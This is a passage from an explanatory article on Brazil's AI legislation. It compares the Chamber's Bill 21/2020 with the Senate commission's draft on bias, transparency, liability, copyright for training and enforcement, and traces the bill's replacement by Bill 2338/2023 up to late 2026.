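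Silva and colleagues at IRIS objected that these principles had little legal force and conflicted with the Constitution and with the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil had recently ratified. They wanted principles that addressed racism by name. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede likewise wanted the law to require AI to be anti-racist. It also wanted impact reports to identify likely harm to Black people and other groups.

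The approved wording is clearly worse on deliberate discrimination. The law should require more than reducing the chance of using software for an unlawful purpose. The recommendation on bias is even stranger because it covers only biases that already break the law, which makes compliance with existing law sound optional. TozziniFreire Advogados argues that nobody can build an algorithm free of all bias. That might justify some caution about accidental errors, but a developer can obey a ban on discriminatory purposes without a perfect algorithm.

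The original text was weaker on accidental bias than the comparison suggests. The hiring software in the earlier example may have learned from the employer's past decisions to prefer men, without anyone intending it. A ban on discriminatory *purposes* might not cover such unintended bias. The "search for neutrality" at least addresses it, but only as a recommendation.

Discrimination would still have been illegal under the LGPD and other laws. The softer wording would have mattered more in negligence claims, where a claimant has to show that the company fell below a required standard. A firm duty to test for bias would have given the rejected applicant such a standard. With only a recommendation, the vendor could have said that it had looked for bias and done what seemed reasonable.

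### What people could find out

The transparency principle in Article 5, V gives people a right to be told clearly when they are communicating directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and who is responsible for operating a system. They can also learn the general criteria that guide a system, but only where there may be a relevant risk to fundamental rights. Trade secrets limit all of these rights, and another law can override them.

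The bill required disclosure of the general criteria only where the risk to fundamental rights was high. A customer could ask whether she was talking to a chatbot even in a low-risk conversation, such as one about a parcel. The Böll Foundation commentary incorrectly applies the high-risk condition to all of the bill's transparency requirements.

IRIS made a better-founded comparison with Article 20 of the LGPD. That article gives people a right to a review of automated decisions that affect their interests, which the bill did not. It also entitles them to clear information about the criteria and procedures behind those decisions, without having to show a risk to fundamental rights. The refused bank customer would learn more from this information than from the bill's "general criteria", which might be only that the model considers income and payment history.

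IRIS concluded that the bill was a step backwards. This would be true if the bill had replaced Article 20 of the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, but Article 4 of the bill required harmony with the LGPD, and the bill's transparency principle gave way to other laws. The customer could most likely have used both the bill and Article 20.

In some cases the bill would have added a right, because Article 5, V was not limited, as Article 20 is, to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If an official signs off on a model's recommendation, a person may have no claim under Article 20. Silva and colleagues at IRIS cited research in which Brazilian government bodies often used automated tools to support human decisions in this way.

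The man police arrested after a false match would have gained more. The LGPD does not apply to data processing done exclusively for public security, as *Ação 04/2021 Nota Técnica* (2021), a note from Brazil's national anti-corruption and anti-money-laundering network (ENCCLA), points out. The bill had no general exception for the police, so he could have asked who operated the system and what general criteria it used. But the vendor's trade secrets might have kept the useful details from him. In its note on the original text, Data Privacy Brasil had argued that once government adopts an AI system, business secrecy should not block transparency or audits, but the approved text had no such rule.

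### Training on copyrighted works

The bill would have removed a copyright claim that authors and publishers might have had over AI training. Under Article 5, VIII, training AI on copyrighted data, databases and texts would not have infringed copyright, provided it did not affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work. The article lists this as a principle, called "data availability", but it would have worked as an exception to copyright law.

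The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, one of the bill's firmest opponents on liability, wanted to keep and widen this provision. Its submission described how the immunologist Helder Nakaya used photographs of a parasite to train software to recognise it through an ordinary microscope, which would help less sophisticated laboratories. If copyright covered that use, he might have had to find and pay the owner of every photograph. Facts are free to use, but Brazilian copyright law also protects databases whose selection or arrangement is original. The network cited a 2022 comparison of research exceptions that placed Brazil's law among the most restrictive in the world.

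It asked for the words "and other intellectual works" after "texts", because the approved wording did not clearly cover images such as Nakaya's photographs. It also argued that authors would lose nothing, since training extracts information from a work without publishing or competing with it.

That is convincing for software that recognises parasites, but much less so for a model that learns from a songwriter's catalogue and then produces songs that people use instead. The songwriter could have argued that this affected the normal exploitation of her work, but the bill did not specify whether competition from a model's output counted or who had to prove the effect. It also did not let owners opt out, whereas the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets them opt out of commercial text and data mining. The exception would have usefully protected researchers but left the courts to decide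 how far it covered generative AI.

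## How the Senate replaced the bill

The Chamber's text reached the Senate on 30 September 2021, but senators did not formally read it into their proceedings until 3 February 2022. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020), lists two documents from the months in between. On 22 November, Senator Rodrigo Cunha of the PSDB party asked that the Senate's science and technology committee examine the bill. Three days later, the parliamentary front for entrepreneurship, a group of legislators from both houses, asked the Senate's leadership to advance the bill and urged senators to approve it.

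Neither request succeeded. On 3 February the Senate's presidency joined the bill to two others on the same subject, so that senators would examine all three together. These were Bill 5051/2019, Senator Styvenson Valentim's set of principles for the use of AI, and Bill 872/2021, which the Chamber had apparently hurried to pre-empt. Two weeks later the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created a commission of jurists to draft a single replacement. Cunha's request had still not been put on the agenda in March 2022, and it lapsed in August 2023, when the Senate sent the bills to a new temporary committee on AI.

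### Pacheco's commission

According to the official summary of Pacheco's act (Senado Federal, 2022), the commission was to help prepare a substitute for the three bills. The summary contains no criticism of any of them, so it doesn't show that the commission was a response to leniency in the Chamber's bill. Pacheco had sufficient reason to create it even if he had no view on leniency, because the Senate had three overlapping texts and could pass only one.

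His choice of members is better evidence that the replacement would probably be stricter. The chair was Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, and the rapporteur was Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor of civil law at the University of Brasília. At least four of the eighteen members had already criticised the bill or worked with people who had. Ana Frazão and Filipe Medon had criticised it in 2021. Juliano Maranhão had co-written the amendments that would have added duties for high-risk systems, and Bruno Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, had found even the stronger original text too weak.

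A company that liked Canziani's text could fairly have complained about this, and about the fact that the commission was made up of jurists, with engineers taking part only as invited speakers. But the critics on the commission did not all want the same law. Maranhão's amendments, for instance, had left a large role for self-regulation.

### Hearings and submissions

The commission began work on 30 March 2022 with 120 days to finish, and in July Pacheco gave it another 120. Its final report describes twelve panels over four days in April and May, with more than fifty speakers and thirty hours of presentations. By 10 June the commission had received 102 written submissions from government, companies, universities and civil society. That month it held a two-day international seminar, whose speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and officials from the European Commission. The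 Senate's advisers added a study of more than 600 pages on how 31 OECD countries supervise AI.

According to the report, most speakers who discussed the structure of the law wanted concrete provisions and not only principles. It quotes twelve of them. Luca Belli, a law professor at FGV, said the choice was between a useless law and one that could be turned into specific, intelligible obligations. Two speakers criticized Bill 21/2020 in particular. Paulo Rená, of the research group IRIS, said it had no method of enforcement, and Raquel Lima Saraiva, of the research institute IP.rec, said it had no sanctions.

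The report quotes four people who favoured a more general law. Two of them, the civil-law professors Anderson Schreiber and Caitlin Mulholland, also had doubts about the bill's fault-based liability. Mulholland thought it premature to legislate on anything beyond principles. Others questioned the timing. Ricardo Campos, who teaches in Frankfurt, said Brazil did not need to be the first country to regulate AI, and Gisela Guedes, another civil-law specialist, was not sure Brazil needed an AI bill at all.

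The commission had invited the speakers, so their twelve-to-four split does not measure wider opinion. It does show that some opponents of the Chamber's liability rule did not support a long, detailed statute.

The members then divided the drafting among five working groups. Bioni led the one on risk, and Miriam Wimmer, a director of the national data-protection authority, led the one on rights and governance. The commission approved its report unanimously on 1 December and delivered it to Pacheco on 6 December 2022.

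### The draft

The commission's draft has 45 articles, compared with ten in the Chamber's text. In their covering statement, the jurists said Brazil could both protect rights and encourage innovation. They argued that clear duties and a known supervisor would give companies legal certainty.

| Subject | Bill 21/2020, approved text | Commission's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk categories | No bans and no high-risk list; regulators weigh the concrete risks of each system | Three banned uses and fourteen high-risk ones; suppliers assess every system before release; an authority can extend the lists |
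| Individual rights | To know when one is talking to AI and who operates it; to learn general criteria where there may be a relevant risk to fundamental rights | To advance notice, an explanation within 15 days (extendable once), a challenge, human review and correction of discriminatory bias |
| Liability | Fault-based unless another law provides otherwise, with separate rules for consumers and public services | Strict for high-risk and banned systems; presumed fault for the rest |
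| Supervision and sanctions | Sector regulators, with no central authority and no penalties | A central authority working with sector regulators; fines of up to R$50 million per infringement; power to suspend systems |

The banned uses are subliminal manipulation that leads people to harm themselves or others, exploitation of the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, and unfair social scoring by government. The high-risk list includes recruitment, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, biometric identification, policing and decisions about welfare benefits.

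For high-risk systems, the draft restored much of what the Chamber had removed from Bismarck's original text. Companies would have to carry out an impact assessment and publish its conclusions, except for trade secrets. In 2021 the Chamber had rejected a Workers' Party proposal for a very similar requirement. The draft also defined AI agents again, this time as suppliers and operators.

The definition of AI was also broader. It covered systems that used logic and encoded knowledge, even if they did not learn from data. A diagnostic program made of doctors' if-then rules would clearly have fallen within the law. The simple benefits calculator probably still would not have, because the definition required a system to infer how to reach its objectives.

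### What would have changed in practice

Under the commission's draft, a health regulator would find it much easier to make companies test chest X-ray software. The draft lists diagnostic software as high-risk and requires tests of its accuracy and robustness, so the regulator would not have to prove that testing was "absolutely necessary". It might still have to specify that the tests use Brazilian patients. The commission kept one of the Chamber's safeguards against hasty regulation by requiring the central authority to hold a public consultation and analyse the impact of its rules before adopting them.

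The woman rejected by hiring software would have gained more. The draft bans indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a group without a reasonable and legitimate justification. The software in her case fits that definition, even if nobody intended the gap between men and women. She could ask for the main factors behind her rejection, and she would not have to prove negligence. She would still have to show that the software harmed her, which remains difficult if she might not have got the job anyway.

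For the man whom police arrested after a false face match, the draft's main change would have been its limits on police before the arrest. Police could run continuous biometric identification in public places only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it for an individual criminal case. They could use it only for crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, searches for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress. An official would also have to review a match before acting on it. The draft stopped short of the ban that the Coalizão Direitos na Rede had wanted, but it restricted police far more than the Chamber's text did. If police had still arrested the man, he could have sued the software company without proving fault, because biometric identification was on the draft's high-risk list.

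The commission repeated one of the Chamber's mistakes. Article 27 of its draft makes suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable *na medida de sua participação no dano*, to the extent of their participation in the damage. Similar wording in the Chamber's bill could have kept the bank customer from collecting her whole loss from the bank. She would have been safer under the commission's draft because it keeps consumer cases under the Consumer Code. The rejected job applicant has no such protection. She could cite Article 27's provision for full compensation, but the employer could reply that it owed only its share.

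The penalties were also lighter than they look for the largest companies. A company could face a fine of up to 2% of its group's turnover in Brazil, but never more than R$50 million per infringement, so a group with R$10 billion in turnover would pay at most 0.5% per infringement. Such a company would probably have worried more about having a system suspended.

The draft was more cautious on copyright than the Chamber's bill. It let research institutions, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries mine protected works, provided this did not compete with the normal exploitation of those works or unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests. Others could mine works for analytical purposes if they had lawful access and did not communicate the works to the public. The exception would probably have covered a university scientist training software on photographs of parasites, but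 probably not a company training a model to write songs, because the jurists said in their covering statement that it was not for expressive purposes.

### The software industry's objections

Loren Spíndola, representing the Brazilian Association of Software Companies (ABES), said on the commission's first panel that Bill 21/2020's definition of AI worked well. On 13 February 2023, ABES and a second business group wrote to the Senate asking it not to vote on the commission's text before a broad public consultation. The second group appears in the Senate's record as "MCB", probably a slip for Movimento Brasil Competitivo (MBC). ABES sent a separate letter that day with the business sector's position on the report, and sent comments on the draft in March.

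Business speakers at the 2022 hearings had made many of the arguments against a draft of this kind. Ana Paula Bialer, a lawyer who later spoke in the Senate as a consultant to MBC, wanted a law that set out principles and advised against detailing individual rights. Andriei Gutierrez, of the digital-economy association camara-e.net, supported an AI law but doubted that data-protection law was a good model for it, because privacy is a fundamental right and AI is a technology. Crisleine Yamaji, of the banking federation Febraban, feared a very broad definition would create uncertainty about software that banks had used for years.

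Yamaji's concern was a good reason to draft the definition carefully. Gutierrez's distinction is less convincing as an argument against the commission's approach, because the draft regulates AI mainly through its effects on people. If a bank refuses someone credit, that person has the same interest in an explanation whether or not lawyers classify AI as a right.

ABES had reason to request consultation even after the hearings and the 102 submissions, because all of those came before the bill was drafted. Nobody outside the commission had been able to comment on the draft's 45 articles.

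The Senate's record lists no written reply to ABES, but the Senate took another 22 months to vote. Its temporary committee held ten hearings in October and November 2023 and four more between July and September 2024. ABES spoke at two of them, one on models of regulation and enforcement and the other on risk categories. The hearings gave the industry ample opportunity to object to the text, though they were not an open consultation on the draft.

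### How Bill 21/2020 ended

Pacheco had asked the commission for a substitute to the existing bills, but in 2023 he filed its draft as a new one, Bill 2338/2023. Because the new bill started in the Senate, senators, not deputies, would have the last word on its text. This cancelled the advantage the Chamber had gained by voting first in 2021, though no public statement from Pacheco shows that this was his aim.

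In August 2023 the Senate joined the new bill to the older ones and sent them to the temporary committee. Its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes of the PL party, recommended from his first report in June 2024 that the Senate pass Bill 2338/2023 and treat Bill 21/2020 as moot. He revised the jurists' text. Senators filed 198 amendments in the committee and later withdrew some of them, and Gomes accepted 27 in full and more than fifty in part. The committee put off a decision in July and approved his rewritten version on 5 December.

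In the last stage, the full Senate granted urgency on the day of the committee's decision and voted five days later. Party leaders were still filing a request for a special debate on the bill on the day of the vote. The Chamber had taken a similar shortcut in 2021, but the Senate committee had spent much longer on the details and had held public hearings on the bill that would replace the others.

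The Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. This made seven other bills moot, leaving senators nothing to decide on them. The seven included the Chamber's Bill 21/2020 and the Senate's own Bill 872/2021. Bill 21/2020 reached the archive at 9:50 that evening, though senators had neither rejected nor amended it.

### Back in the Chamber

Bill 2338/2023 then went to the Chamber, which set up a special committee in 2025. Luisa Canziani, who had written the text the Senate had just archived, became the committee's chair. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the PP party, is responsible for proposing the Chamber's version.

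By June 2026 Ribeiro had not finished his report. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week for this reason. Motta also said that progress depended on talks with the Senate, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. This makes sense because the Senate has the last word, and the Chamber would gain little by passing changes that senators would later remove.

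In July Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). It was still in the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

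Caldero also notes that the bill would make AI developers pay rights holders, whereas the Chamber's 2021 text contained a copyright exception.

It is too early to know whether Ribeiro will bring back other ideas from Bill 21/2020, such as its limits on new regulation or its preference for fault-based liability. The closest hint is his call, at a conference in Portugal, for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). Canziani defended her bill in similar terms, as a flexible law for a changing technology. But the phrase would suit the commission's draft equally well, since that draft let an authority update the list of high-risk uses without waiting for Congress.
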